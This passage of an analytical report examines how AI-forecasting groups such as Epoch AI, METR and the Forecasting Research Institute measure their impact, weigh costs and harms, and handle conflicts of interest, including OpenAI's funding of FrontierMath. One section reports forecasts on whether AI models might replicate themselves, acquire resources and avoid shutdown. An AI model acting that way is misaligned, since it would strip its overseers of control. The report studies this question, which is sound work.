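An expert median is the easiest of the four to quote and perhaps the easiest to mistake for a consensus. If half of a panel expects AGI by 2035 and the other half expects it after 2080, the median falls somewhere in the 45 years between, when nobody on the panel expects it. Publishing the dates for the earliest and latest quarters of the panel alongside the median would show the split.

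## How do the groups assess their own impact?

Several of the groups publish accounts of what their work has achieved, often in an annual report or on a page that asks for donations. These accounts mix weak and strong evidence, so a count of website visitors may appear next to a claim about government policy. Sorting the evidence into five levels makes it easier to judge. Suppose Epoch AI estimates how much electricity AI training will need in a particular region:

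| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Did the group produce something? | Epoch publishes the estimate |
| Reach | Did anyone see it? | An official at the grid operator reads it |
| Use | Did anyone rely on it in their own work? | She puts it into her forecast of demand |
| Changed decision | Did anyone act differently because of it? | The operator approves a power line that it would otherwise have postponed |
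| Better outcome | Did that improve anything? | The region avoids a shortage |

Money and staff are inputs, which come before the first level.

Evidence for the top two levels is hard to get because nobody can observe what would have happened without the work. The work's counterfactual impact is the difference it made to what happened. If the operator would have approved the line anyway, because two consultants had given it similar figures, Epoch's estimate had no counterfactual impact, even though the official read and used it.

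### What Epoch has counted since 2022

Epoch AI has published an impact report for every year since its founding. Its web summary for 2022 mostly lists the group's resources: 13 staff, equivalent to nine full-time employees, and a $1.96 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving. It also includes one favourable quotation, from the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt.

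The next report, Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report*, opened with a much stronger claim of "a direct impact on government policies", which would mean that a government decision had changed. The evidence it gave was weaker, and it didn't name a policy that had changed. It listed consultations and collaborations with Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, a paper on the risks of advanced AI in which the department discussed Epoch's research, and evidence that Epoch submitted to a House of Lords inquiry.

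The same report shows that Epoch was already working with the Joint Research Centre in 2023. Unlike the consultations in the 2024 report, some of that work may have come before EU negotiators settled their compute threshold that December. Epoch didn't say when in the year the work took place or what it covered.

For 2024, Epoch AI counted 20 major releases, 229,000 website users and 1,700 other websites linking to its own. It also wrote that its study of whether AI training could keep growing until 2030 was already helping governments plan infrastructure. Its only government example was a discussion of the study by the Congressional Budget Office, which analyses budgets for Congress and doesn't plan infrastructure. That discussion is good evidence that someone in government read the study, but not that anyone changed their plans because of it.

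The main items in Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) belong on these levels:

| Item | Level |
|---|---|
| $10.3 million raised, $5 million spent, 21 full-time staff | Input |
| Over 100 outputs | Output |
| 987,000 website users | Reach |
| 107 notable mentions in media and reports | Reach, and in some cases use |
| 13 commissioned projects and consultations | Output, and probably use by the clients |
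| Testimonials from a survey | Mostly use |

Epoch's total number of outputs is a poor measure of how much research it did. The total includes 40 newsletter issues, ten times as many as in 2024, and 14 interviews and explainer videos. A months-long satellite survey of data centres counts the same as a newsletter issue that took days.

Epoch's website had 229,000 visitors in 2024 and more than four times as many in 2025, but the number of people who used its work may have grown much less. Suppose 1,000 of the 2024 visitors were officials or analysts who relied on Epoch's data. If the extra visitors in 2025 mostly came to see which AI model had the highest score, the number of such analysts and officials might have risen to only 1,200. The most visited page was in fact the front page of Epoch's benchmark collection. Epoch could learn more by asking a random sample of visitors why they came.

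Epoch AI's figures for notable mentions are inconsistent. Epoch wrote that the 107 mentions in 2025 were twice as many as in 2024, which implies about 53 in 2024. But in its report for that year, it claimed more than 200. Other growth figures in the 2025 report, such as website users growing to 4.3 times the 2024 number, do match the earlier figures. Epoch probably adopted a stricter definition of "notable", but neither report defines the term, so readers can't tell whether mentions doubled or fell by half.

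The 2025 report highlights four of the mentions, including a forecast published with *AI 2027*. That forecast uses Epoch's work, but it comes from another analysis group, the AI Futures Project. Epoch influences a government decision through it only if the AI Futures Project does.

### The people Epoch quotes

The testimonials are the best evidence in the 2025 report because they describe what particular people did with the work. Epoch quotes ten respondents to its impact survey, and nine describe using its work in some way. Two researchers at policy institutes say they cite Epoch more than almost any other source. A safety researcher had an AI model turn Epoch's statistics into flashcards so he could memorise them. The tenth respondent, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, reported that people on all sides of the AI debate in Washington trust Epoch, which may make them more likely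 to use its work but doesn't show that they do.

None of the ten names a decision that would have gone differently without Epoch. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving comes closest. He wrote that Epoch's reports had often supplied numbers for an analysis of when advanced AI will arrive, a question he called central to his organisation's strategy for AI grants. He didn't say whether the analysis had changed any grants. He also isn't a disinterested witness, because his organisation, under its old name, provided most of the $7 million that Epoch raised in 2023.

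Epoch chose whom to survey and which answers to print. It described the respondents as people who benefit from its work, so they were unlikely to include anyone who found it useless. It didn't publish how many people it asked or how many replied. If it had written to 300 people and only 5% had found its work useful, it would still have had 15 favourable answers to choose from. None of the ten people whose answers it printed is a serving government official, although Epoch briefed many officials that year.

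The 2024 report repeats a quote from the 2023 report in which Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, praises the quality of Epoch's research. The quote therefore can't be evidence about the work done in 2024.

The survey answers also leave out what people would have done without Epoch. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote that his team used the ECI to estimate how fast AI software had been improving, and put the result into its forecasting model. The team might have got almost the same figure from METR's data, in which case the ECI made little difference, or it might have had to guess and come up with half the true rate. Epoch could ask respondents like Lifland which source they would have used instead, and he could rerun the model with that source's number. The change in the forecast date would show how much the ECI mattered.

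Epoch also uses its reports to raise money, and it asks for $3 million near the top of the 2025 report and again at the end. This gives it a reason to pick flattering comparisons and leave out projects that nobody used. Epoch did publish one unflattering number, a 30% fall in reports and papers. Its successes would be more believable if it also listed the projects that failed to find an audience.

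Even Epoch's supporters may have seen little evidence of its impact. One donor on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, thought Epoch's work was far better than any competitor's but was less sure how well it reached decision-makers. The donor had seen "scattered examples" of use, such as Epoch's graphs in a slide deck by Microsoft's chief executive. The donor gave a token amount, mainly because of the quality of the research, and called the case for Epoch's impact a best guess.

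### What METR, the AI Futures Project and AI Impacts report

METR's *Why donate?* page describes the group's main studies and makes one claim about their use, that its research is "now central to forecasts" of when AI will transform society. Outsiders can check this claim, and good evidence supports it. The AI Futures Project changed its forecast dates in April 2026 because of METR's time horizons, and again in November because of METR's estimate for Anthropic. These changes show that forecasters use METR's research, but it has an impact beyond forecasting only if someone acts on the forecasts.

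METR also lists its partners. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it gives technical assistance to the EU AI Office. Such access is hard to get and gives METR contact with people who make important decisions. To show that it influenced those decisions, METR would need an example of a company that added a safeguard or delayed a model because of its findings.

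One of METR's own studies is a reason to be careful with testimonials. In a randomised experiment, METR found that experienced programmers consistently overestimated how much AI tools helped them. A policy researcher may well misjudge how much a report she read six months ago influenced her, given that programmers misjudge a tool they use all day.

The AI Futures Project argues on Manifund that its work can help because people trying to make advanced AI go well often lack a detailed picture of the future and so make foreseeable mistakes. For example, it says they underestimate the effects of AI that companies use internally before releasing it, or the role of the US president and executive branch. The group could test this account by asking a few hundred people in AI policy about these two subjects before and after they read one of its scenarios. So far, its best-known figures, such as the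 almost one million visitors to the *AI 2027* website, measure reach.

In AI Impacts' yearly review for 2022, Stewart and Grace (2022) reported that the staff had grown from two to seven and that more than 250 people had applied for the new jobs. Both figures measure inputs, though the applications also show that people had heard of the organisation.

### What the Forecasting Research Institute can show

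The Forecasting Research Institute explained its impact in public after someone who had once ranked first on Manifold, a forecasting website, wrote *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. He pointed out that animal charities can show how many hens are out of cages and malaria charities can show how many lives they have saved, but he saw little evidence that any forecast had led to "demonstrably better decisions". He wanted evidence from the top two of the five levels.

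Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, replied in the comments in 2026. He shared many of the concerns and conceded that the impact of forecasting research so far was "far from the dream" he had long had for it. But he thought the critic had overlooked a good deal. His examples belong on these levels:

| Example | Level |
|---|---|
| Talks and continuing contacts with the Congressional Budget Office and British and American government bodies | Reach |
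| Citations in the *International AI Safety Report*, the *AI Index* and reports by the think tank RAND | Reach, and in some cases use |
| Commissioned research for Coefficient Giving's grantmaking | Use |
| A role in Open Philanthropy's decision to fund new AI benchmarks | Changed decision, partly |
| Advice that informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models | Changed decision, if the confidential details bear it out |

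Rosenberg also mentioned ForecastBench, a benchmark of how well AI makes forecasts. Its trend suggested that AI could match the best human forecasters in about a year, which interested senior people in American national security. Their interest counts as reach, but because he couldn't share what they did with the finding, outsiders can't tell whether it had any further effect.

Because much of its work is confidential, the institute mainly shows its case studies to its funders and lets them judge the impact. This provides some check, since a funder can ask awkward questions and perhaps phone the official concerned. But a funder that has already paid for the work may prefer to believe it succeeded. The institute could instead let an independent evaluator interview the decision-makers under a confidentiality agreement and publish only how many cases reached each level.

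The institute also sets itself targets for prominent citations. Citations are easy to count, and Rosenberg regards them as one reasonable measure for research whose benefits are spread widely. But a target could encourage the institute to publish whatever is easiest to quote. A report that gives one median date will probably be cited more often than one that explains why the panel disagrees, even if the explanation would be more useful to an official.

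### Why this kind of impact is hard to measure

Rosenberg said most attempts to evaluate think tanks and similar research had disappointed him. He compared the institute to Epoch and to Our World in Data, a website of statistics on global problems, because the benefits of such work are spread over many people. A malaria charity can count the nets it hands out and compare deaths in villages with and without them, but an analysis group can't make a similar comparison between countries with and without its data.

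Several groups may also contribute to the same decision. Suppose an official tightens a rule after reading a forecast in which the AI Futures Project used METR's time horizons and Epoch's capability scores. If the forecast would not have convinced her without both inputs, each of the three groups can truthfully claim that the rule would not have changed without its work. A donor who added up their impact reports would count the same rule change three times.

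Another difficulty is that the largest successes may be rare. A group with a 10% chance each year of changing a major decision has a 66% chance of no such success in its first four years, even though it may be well worth supporting. With ten such groups, each independent of the others, the chance of no success among them in four years is only about 1.5%. A lack of successes across the whole field would therefore be strong evidence against it, provided outsiders could see the successes. Confidentiality weakens this argument because some successes may have been kept private.

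A warning can also prevent harm without leaving evidence that it did. If METR told a company that its monitoring was weak and the company fixed it, any accident this prevented would not appear in any statistics.

Some of the benefit may come from the process of making forecasts rather than from the published results, and an evaluation that counted only citations would not measure it. A grantmaker at the charity Founders Pledge, who commented on the same post, had investigated a grant to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank. Almost everyone the grantmaker interviewed saw accurate forecasts as a side effect. They mainly valued having to write clear questions, bring disagreements into the open and break their reasoning into steps.

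Finally, evidence of influence alone can't show that the work did good, because even a well-informed decision can turn out badly.

### Methods that could do better

Evaluators can use process tracing, among other methods, to study one-off decisions. They look for evidence of each step between a group's work and the decision, and ask how likely that evidence would be if the work had made no difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's role in the benchmark programme would be a good case for this method because much of the record is public.

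The institute's tournament on threats to humanity ended in October 2022. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks that would measure how well AI agents do important real-world tasks. It argued that existing benchmarks couldn't settle the debate about how dangerous AI would soon be, and supported this in the footnotes with a result from the tournament. The most worried third of participants gave a median 7.5% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the least worried third gave 0.01%. Yet both groups made nearly the same forecasts for two leading benchmarks, so even knowing the future scores exactly would have done little to resolve their disagreement.

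The dates fit, and the result supports the central argument for the programme. Open Philanthropy also thanked Ezra Karger of the institute for comments on a draft. According to Rosenberg's reply to *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, the institute heard that the tournament had played a role in the programme's conception and launch. But Open Philanthropy could have decided on the programme first and then looked for supporting evidence.

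A calculation with invented numbers shows why some evidence is worth more than the rest. Suppose an evaluator starts out 50% sure that the tournament influenced the decision:

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the tournament mattered | Chance if it didn't | How sure she should then be |
|---|---|---|---|
| A footnote cites the tournament | 90% | 50% | 64% |
| An early internal memo proposes the programme because of the tournament | 30% | 2% | 94% |

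The footnote changes her view only a little because a programme unconnected to the tournament might easily have cited it too. The memo would be much stronger evidence, but only Open Philanthropy could say whether it exists.

The same method can trace later effects. Open Philanthropy made $25 million in grants through the programme. It later reported in its *Request for Proposals* that the British and American AI safety institutes had used two of the resulting benchmarks, one on biology research and one on cybersecurity, to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The tournament's influence can therefore be traced to government testing of AI models, which is further than for most of this research. To establish the next level of impact, an evaluator would have to find a company that changed a release or a safeguard because of those tests.

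Contribution analysis works better when a decision has several causes. The evaluator lists each possible cause and looks for evidence of how much it mattered. For example, in April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder about a year and a half earlier. On a simple extrapolation, his good impression of Claude Opus 4.6 accounts for more than six months of this shift, which leaves at most about a year for METR's faster trend and everything else. Epoch's index had also shown faster progress, so he might have moved his date somewhat even without METR. He could test this by running the forecasting model with METR's older figures.

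Evaluators can avoid some of this guesswork by asking decision-makers beforehand what would change their minds. In a similar exercise, a follow-up to the institute's tournament asked worried and sceptical participants how likely it was that ARC Evals (now METR) or a similar project would find by 2030 that AI models could devise ways to replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median forecast was 28.3% in the worried group and 1% among the sceptics. Open Philanthropy reported that the sceptics would become more concerned if an organisation did find this, so such a result from METR would be more likely to change their minds than another record on a mathematics test.

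METR could ask officials the same kind of question before it publishes. For example, it could ask ten of them to write down what they would do if its next estimate of how much AI speeds up research were below 1.5-fold, between 1.5- and 2.5-fold, or higher. If eight give the same answer for all three ranges, the estimate can't affect them much, however accurate it is. If the other two say they would order an audit above 2.5-fold, and the estimate is 3-fold, METR can check a few months later whether they did. People don't always do what they said they would, but a written answer is harder to reinterpret later than a memory.

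A group would get the clearest evidence of its impact by briefing a random half of the people on a list and comparing what the two halves then do. Experiments on the public have measured opinions this way, but studies of decisions are rare. A commenter on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, who uses forecasts to plan economics experiments, was preparing a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decision-making.

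Career choices would be a good subject for such a trial in AI. Rosenberg believes that forecasts of AI progress have had major effects on them, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, takes such forecasts into account. It could send the latest expert forecasts to a random half of the people who ask it for advice, then find out a year later how many in each half had changed their plans. If 10% did so without the forecasts and 20% with them, the trial would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would understate the effect, because the forecasts are public and some people in the comparison group would read them anyway.

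A government doesn't make 400 similar decisions about AI in a year, so nobody could run this trial on laws. A group could still randomise which legislators' offices it briefs, then compare the questions that briefed and unbriefed offices ask or the amendments they support. But staff from different offices talk to each other, so information from a good briefing would soon reach the unbriefed offices.

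## Is the work worth its cost, and can it do harm?

Even if an analysis group could prove that it had changed a decision, the change might not be worth the money and time spent on the work. Marcus Abramovitch, the former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, wants funders to stop paying for forecasting. He estimated that it had received close to $100 million from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and that people had spent thousands of working years on it. He saw little evidence that this had led to better decisions.

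Abramovitch thinks forecasters, like blockchain promoters, made the mistake of starting with a tool they liked and then looking for problems it could solve. In his view, forecasting keeps getting funded because it is fun and has become part of the movement's culture. Some funders might defend such grants by saying that most risky projects fail but a few do enormous good. He replies that these funders would also have to stop funding the projects that fail.

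Rosenberg of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that governments and philanthropists are spending many billions of dollars on AI policy, so it is reasonable to spend a very small fraction of that on better forecasts. His example was economists, who strongly influence how governments respond to AI's economic effects. Some AI researchers think top economists are badly wrong about those effects. If somebody records now what each side expects, governments can see later whose advice to trust. Such a record is cheap and could be valuable, but only if officials consult it.

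Rosenberg compared the institute with think tanks and free public research organisations, which rarely have measured results either. That makes the institute's lack of them less damning, but it isn't a reason to fund any of these organisations. Another commenter pointed out that nearly all of Rosenberg's case rested on AI, so forecasting should compete with other AI safety work for funding, and Rosenberg broadly agreed. That is a demanding comparison, because the same money could pay for researchers who test safeguards.

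### What the money paid for

Much of this dispute concerns websites and tools for making predictions. Abramovitch listed Metaculus, Manifold, a programming language for estimates and Rosenberg's institute among the recipients, and said the institute had received tens of millions of dollars. He complained that funders had paid for platforms when they could have paid good forecasters to answer important questions. He said he mostly meant the kind of forecasting that Tetlock studies, in which people put probabilities on well-defined questions, but he also included *AI 2027*.

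Abramovitch's list doesn't include collecting data on chips or testing models. Epoch AI lists about $48 million in grants from Coefficient Giving since 2022, and his argument is little help in judging whether that money was well spent. An estimate of a data centre's computing power can be useful even if nobody bases a forecast on it.

The effort involved also varies widely. Hundreds of people forecast benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue in one yearly survey. One of its organisers spent 18 hours setting up the 2026 edition and guessed that others had spent 20 to 60. The organiser was unsure how much impact the survey had and called the decision to run it again borderline. But a project that takes about two working weeks doesn't have to achieve much to be worthwhile.

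The Founders Pledge grantmaker who commented on Abramovitch's post shared some of his scepticism but thought it was too soon to know whether the grants had worked. They also thought funders should decide separately whether to fund more accurate forecasts, wider use of forecasting, forecasting skills inside influential institutions, or good forecasts that anyone can use. More accuracy seemed to the grantmaker a poor use of money, because they knew of no important institution that would respond differently to a 63% forecast than to a 65% one.

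### The end of the Forecasting Fund

On 30 March 2026, Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund, which had paid for platforms, tournaments, research on methods, and projects that promoted forecasting for high-stakes decisions. It still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, such as its fund for AI.

The funder formerly called Open Philanthropy had planned to spend $8 million to $10 million on AI tools that help people forecast and reason. On 25 February, it said in an update to the call for proposals that it expected to support fewer projects than it had announced.

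Neither announcement gives a reason for closing the fund, nor do Coefficient Giving's regular updates for 2026. Abramovitch was happy to see the fund close, but without a stated reason, the closure isn't evidence that the funder agreed with him. He didn't expect Coefficient Giving's forecasting grants to fall below $5 million in 2026 or 2027. The funder also still supports work that tracks AI progress. In October 2026 it gave Epoch AI $22.7 million, by far its largest grant to the group.

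### When a forecast is worth paying for

A forecast is valuable to a decision-maker if it could change what she does. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 40% chance that timelines are short, meaning that advanced AI will arrive soon. She can support one of two programmes, which do different amounts of good:

| | Short timelines (40%) | Long timelines (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 10 | 2 | 5.2 |
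| Programme B | 4 | 8 | 6.4 |

Without a forecast, she should choose B. Now suppose she can get a forecast that is right 70% of the time, whether timelines are short or long. She will choose A if it points to short timelines and B if it points to long ones. In 100 such situations, timelines would be short in 40, and the forecast would be right in 28 of those. Timelines would be long in the other 60, and it would be right in 42. Her average result would be:

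(28 × 10 + 12 × 4 + 42 × 8 + 18 × 2) / 100 = 7.0

The forecast therefore adds 0.6 to the 6.4 she would get from B. With perfect knowledge she would get 8.8, so no forecast can be worth more than 2.4 to her. Even a perfect forecast is worth nothing to her if she would never switch from B, perhaps because she has already promised the money.

Her result also depends on how accurate the forecast is:

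| How often the forecast is right | Result if she follows it | Gain over choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.8 | −0.6 |
| 60% | 6.4 | 0 |
| 70% | 7.0 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 8.8 | 2.4 |

A forecast that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing to her because it can raise the chance of short timelines to at most 50%, where A and B are equally good. Following a forecast that is no better than a coin toss would leave her worse off than ignoring it.

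She should switch to A only when the chance of short timelines is above 50%, so a change from 45% to 55% can affect her choice, but a change from 63% to 65% can't. Open Philanthropy used a similar idea to explain which forecasts it wanted to fund. If an election candidate's chance of winning rises from 45% to 60%, most people have no clear reason to do anything differently. An estimate of emissions under a carbon tax is often more useful, because it can help a government decide whether to introduce the tax.

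The same example can be used to test Rosenberg's argument that spending a little on forecasts can inform how much larger sums are spent. If the funder has $100 million and her results grow in proportion to her spending, she could pay up to about $8.6 million for the 70% forecast without ending up worse off. This assumes she is certain to get the forecast in time and act on it. If the chance of that is only 10%, she should pay at most about $0.9 million, and if it is 1%, about $94,000. Abramovitch distrusts arguments that multiply a small chance by a large sum, because people are very bad at estimating small chances. Here, mistaking a 1% chance for 10% would lead the funder to pay about ten times too much.

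Publishing forecasts strengthens the case for funding them, since ten funders could use the same forecast at no extra cost. It also partly answers Abramovitch's question of why nobody pays the best forecasters on prediction markets to work on important questions, because each funder might wait for someone else to pay. But that doesn't explain why a company wouldn't pay for forecasts that only it can use.

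Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a real funder in a similar position. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, had started each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow down. By March 2026, he saw continued fast progress as the default. He cited the ECI, METR's time horizons and the Forecasting Research Institute's evidence that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks. His organisation's leaders were paying more attention to short timelines, and a colleague was building a team to prepare for them.

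This is good evidence that the groups' work affected a major funder's thinking, but its effect on grants is less clear. Coefficient Giving more than tripled its spending on technical AI safety to $157 million in 2025. Berger said it did so because more capable models had made practical safety research easier, so progress now depended mainly on money and talent.

Berger also favours work that seems good across many possible futures, and forecasts are less valuable when such work is available. Suppose the funder in the example can also support a programme C, which does 7 units of good whenever advanced AI arrives. She would get 7 units without any forecast and 7.06 with the 70% forecast, so the forecast's value falls from 0.6 units to 0.06.

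### Measurements that help developers

The groups' work can do harm as well as good. If faster AI progress is dangerous, one harm is that the work helps companies make their models more capable. A hard benchmark, for example, is a good way for a developer to find out which of two training methods worked better.

Epoch AI acknowledges that many of its projects may advance the state of the art. Its examples include FrontierMath, its studies of what might stop companies scaling up, and its research on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more computing power and data. Epoch defends this work by saying it aims to inform the public, but that aim doesn't reduce the work's side effects. A better defence would be that companies could have got the same help elsewhere. For example, OpenAI could have hired mathematicians to write hard problems itself, so Epoch may have saved the company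 only some time and trouble.

The risk also differs between projects. A satellite estimate of a data centre's capacity won't help anyone train a better model, but a program that checks solutions to unsolved mathematics problems might, because a developer could use it to reward a model during training. Epoch lists work for OpenAI in 2026 on such a program for its open problems, but doesn't say how OpenAI uses it.

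Open Philanthropy considered the same risk in its call for AI forecasting tools, worrying that the projects might generate useful training data or encourage developers to chase benchmark scores. It decided that the net effect was more likely to be positive, partly because the sums were modest and partly because the tools might make models more transparent and truthful. But the modest sums may also limit how much the projects can improve safety.

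### Forecasts and racing

A forecast that powerful AI is close could lead companies or governments to rush to build it. If they expect whoever builds it first to gain a lasting advantage, each has a reason to skip precautions.

Estimates of the gap between rivals may matter more here than the date. Suppose a company wants to spend six months testing a model before using it for research. If it thinks it is nine months ahead, it can run the tests and keep its lead, but if it thinks it is two months ahead, it will expect to finish four months behind. *AI 2027* overstated the leading company's lead, and its authors' later, smaller estimate gives that company a stronger reason to race.

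But a close race also gives each side a stronger reason to want an agreement, because neither can be confident of winning. An agreement would need a way for each side to check what the other is doing, and outside data on chips and data centres could help. Companies might well race even without public forecasts, because they know their own progress and can watch their rivals.

Governments know less than companies and may be easier to influence. Vice President Vance voiced worry about China after reading *AI 2027*, but this is weak evidence that forecasts encourage racing, since he could easily have been worried already.

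### False alarms and false reassurance

Abramovitch expects that events in *AI 2027* won't happen even in twice the time the scenario allows, and he thinks this will make people who work on AI safety look like the boy who cried wolf. In the scenario, for example, a robot economy fills large parts of the ocean by early 2030. He offered to bet that robots would occupy less than 20% of the ocean even at the end of 2032.

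Lifland also thought Abramovitch would probably win that bet, and gave the robots about a 33% chance. He too was quite worried about losing credibility, but very unsure how large the problem was. He guessed that many people would still give the authors some credit if most staff at the leading AI company could no longer contribute anything useful by 2030, instead of by June 2027 as in the scenario. He was encouraged that readers had so far often asked whether events were moving in the scenario's direction, but accepted that this might change if events moved further from the scenario.

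When an event a group warned about doesn't happen, how much trust the group should lose depends on the probability it gave. Suppose a reader thinks a group is equally likely to be well calibrated or alarmist, and that the events an alarmist group warns about happen only 10% of the time. The group gives some event a 50% chance by the end of 2027, and it doesn't happen. The reader's confidence that the group is well calibrated should fall from 50% to 36%. But if she wrongly remembers the forecast as 95%, her confidence will fall to 5%. Many readers made a similar mistake about *AI 2027*, so it could lose much more trust than its actual forecasts deserve. Other groups could lose trust too if the public doesn't distinguish between them.

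Forecasters could protect their reputations by never mentioning early dates, but then nobody would hear about unlikely but serious risks. A 20% chance of a disaster next year deserves a warning, even though the disaster will not happen in four out of five such cases.

A reassuring forecast can also do harm. One of Rosenberg's critics thought the superforecasters in the institute's tournament had put the chance of human extinction from AI far too low, and that the institute's advice might therefore have made AI companies' safety policies worse. Rosenberg replied that the advice had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and subject experts had agreed fairly closely. That agreement makes the advice easier to defend, but both groups could still be wrong.

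### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, a forecast about AI can change what people do, which can change whether the forecast comes true.

Some forecasts help to bring about what they predict. In *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, an issue of his newsletter, Sempere (2026) observed that a project is more likely to succeed when more people are excited about it. For example, a company might have a 20% chance of success if investors expect 20%, because few would invest, and a 70% chance if they expect 70%, because many would. Either forecast would be accurate if investors believed it, so a forecaster couldn't choose between them on accuracy alone. Sempere therefore promotes projects he likes, but he distinguishes promotion from prediction.

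Forecasts of rapid AI progress could work the same way if they attract investors whose money pays for more computing power. In his letter for Coefficient Giving, Berger noted that expecting growth to continue because it has continued so far can also drive financial bubbles.

Warnings tend to have the opposite effect. Suppose an AI accident has a 40% chance of happening if nobody acts, and the government takes more precautions when the published forecast is higher:

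actual chance = 40% − half the published forecast

Suppose a danger has a 40% chance of occurring without precautions, and publishing a forecast prompts precautions that lower that chance by half the published figure. If a forecaster publishes 40%, the actual chance falls to 20%, so her forecast is too high. To be accurate, she would have to publish about 27%, because 40% minus half of 27% is about 27%. But the danger would then be about seven percentage points more likely than if she had published 40%. If people judge her only by her accuracy, she has a reason to publish the lower, less useful figure.

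A forecaster can avoid this problem by giving two conditional forecasts, such as 40% if the government does nothing and 20% if it orders specific precautions. The AI Futures Project does part of this by assuming no deliberate slowdown.

A warning that people heed will often look wrong afterwards. Suppose ten companies each have a 40% chance of a serious accident, and a forecaster warns them all. They improve their monitoring, which cuts the chance to 10%, and one company has an accident instead of the expected four. The forecaster looks alarmist, while a sceptic who gave each company a 10% chance looks perfectly calibrated. If companies trust the sceptic next time, they may skip the precautions that reduced the number of accidents.

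If a predicted accident doesn't happen, the warning may have been wrong, or people may have acted on it and prevented the accident. An evaluator could look at companies that ignored the warning to help tell which. If the warning gave a 40% chance of an accident and about 40% of those companies had one, it was probably accurate, provided they weren't more careless than the others to begin with. This comparison isn't possible for a single worldwide decision, such as an agreement between governments to slow AI development.

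People can also stop heeding a warning before the danger has passed. Sempere quotes an essay about George H. Butler, who had described how American policy could lead to escalation. When events seemed to support the optimists, "foresight lost its authority", and the United States took the path he had described. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, people may likewise conclude that the danger is over, even though the forecasters always thought such an AI might arrive later.

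## How independent are they of funders and AI companies?

A group can raise false alarms or give false reassurance through honest mistakes, but it could also be biased by who pays it, where its staff hope to work next or which policy it wants. The best-documented conflict of interest in the field involves FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark.

### What OpenAI bought

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of new, unpublished problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said the model had solved about 25% of them. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. The same day, Epoch updated its paper to thank OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", but didn't mention that OpenAI could see the problems.

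OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath became widely known in January 2025, when a contractor on the project complained in the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*).

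Epoch AI then published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and all the solutions except those to 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's role, which it requested before the November announcement but received only shortly before OpenAI unveiled o3.

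The contract explains why the public didn't know, but it is a poor excuse for not telling the mathematicians, because Epoch was free to tell them that an AI company was paying. It told only those who asked. Some mathematicians might have refused to take part if they had known, since a hard benchmark can help a developer improve its models. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch should have made openness with contributors a non-negotiable part of the deal.

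Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch could check results independently using a holdout set OpenAI hadn't seen. But Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that his team was still developing that set. Glazer believed OpenAI's score was legitimate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it yet.

### What access did to the scores

The released version of o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, as Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, OpenAI may have given the model more computing power or better tools, and it tested the model on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the o3 that OpenAI showed in December,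 said the released o3 was a different and smaller model (quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*).

Epoch AI has since compared how OpenAI's models do on problems whose solutions OpenAI has and on problems Epoch held out. The figures are in Epoch's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* (the hardest tier) and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch holds them out |
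|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 problems | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

A model that had memorised solutions should do better on the problems in the first column. Both models did worse on them in Tier 4, and Epoch concluded that there was no evidence of overfitting. But the comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard, and the held-out problems in Tier 4 are probably easier. If they were equally hard, GPT-5.2 Pro would have a lead at least as large on the held-out set by chance only about 2% of the time.

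On Tiers 1–3 the gap is reversed. Epoch says it isn't statistically significant, but with only 53 held-out problems, the true gap could be anywhere from about −5 to 25 points. So these results make wholesale memorisation unlikely but can't rule out a modest advantage.

Epoch could learn more by publishing the same split for other companies' models. If a Google model also did 30 points better on Tier 4's held-out problems, those problems are easier. If it did 45 points better, OpenAI's access may have added 15 points to its model's score on the rest.

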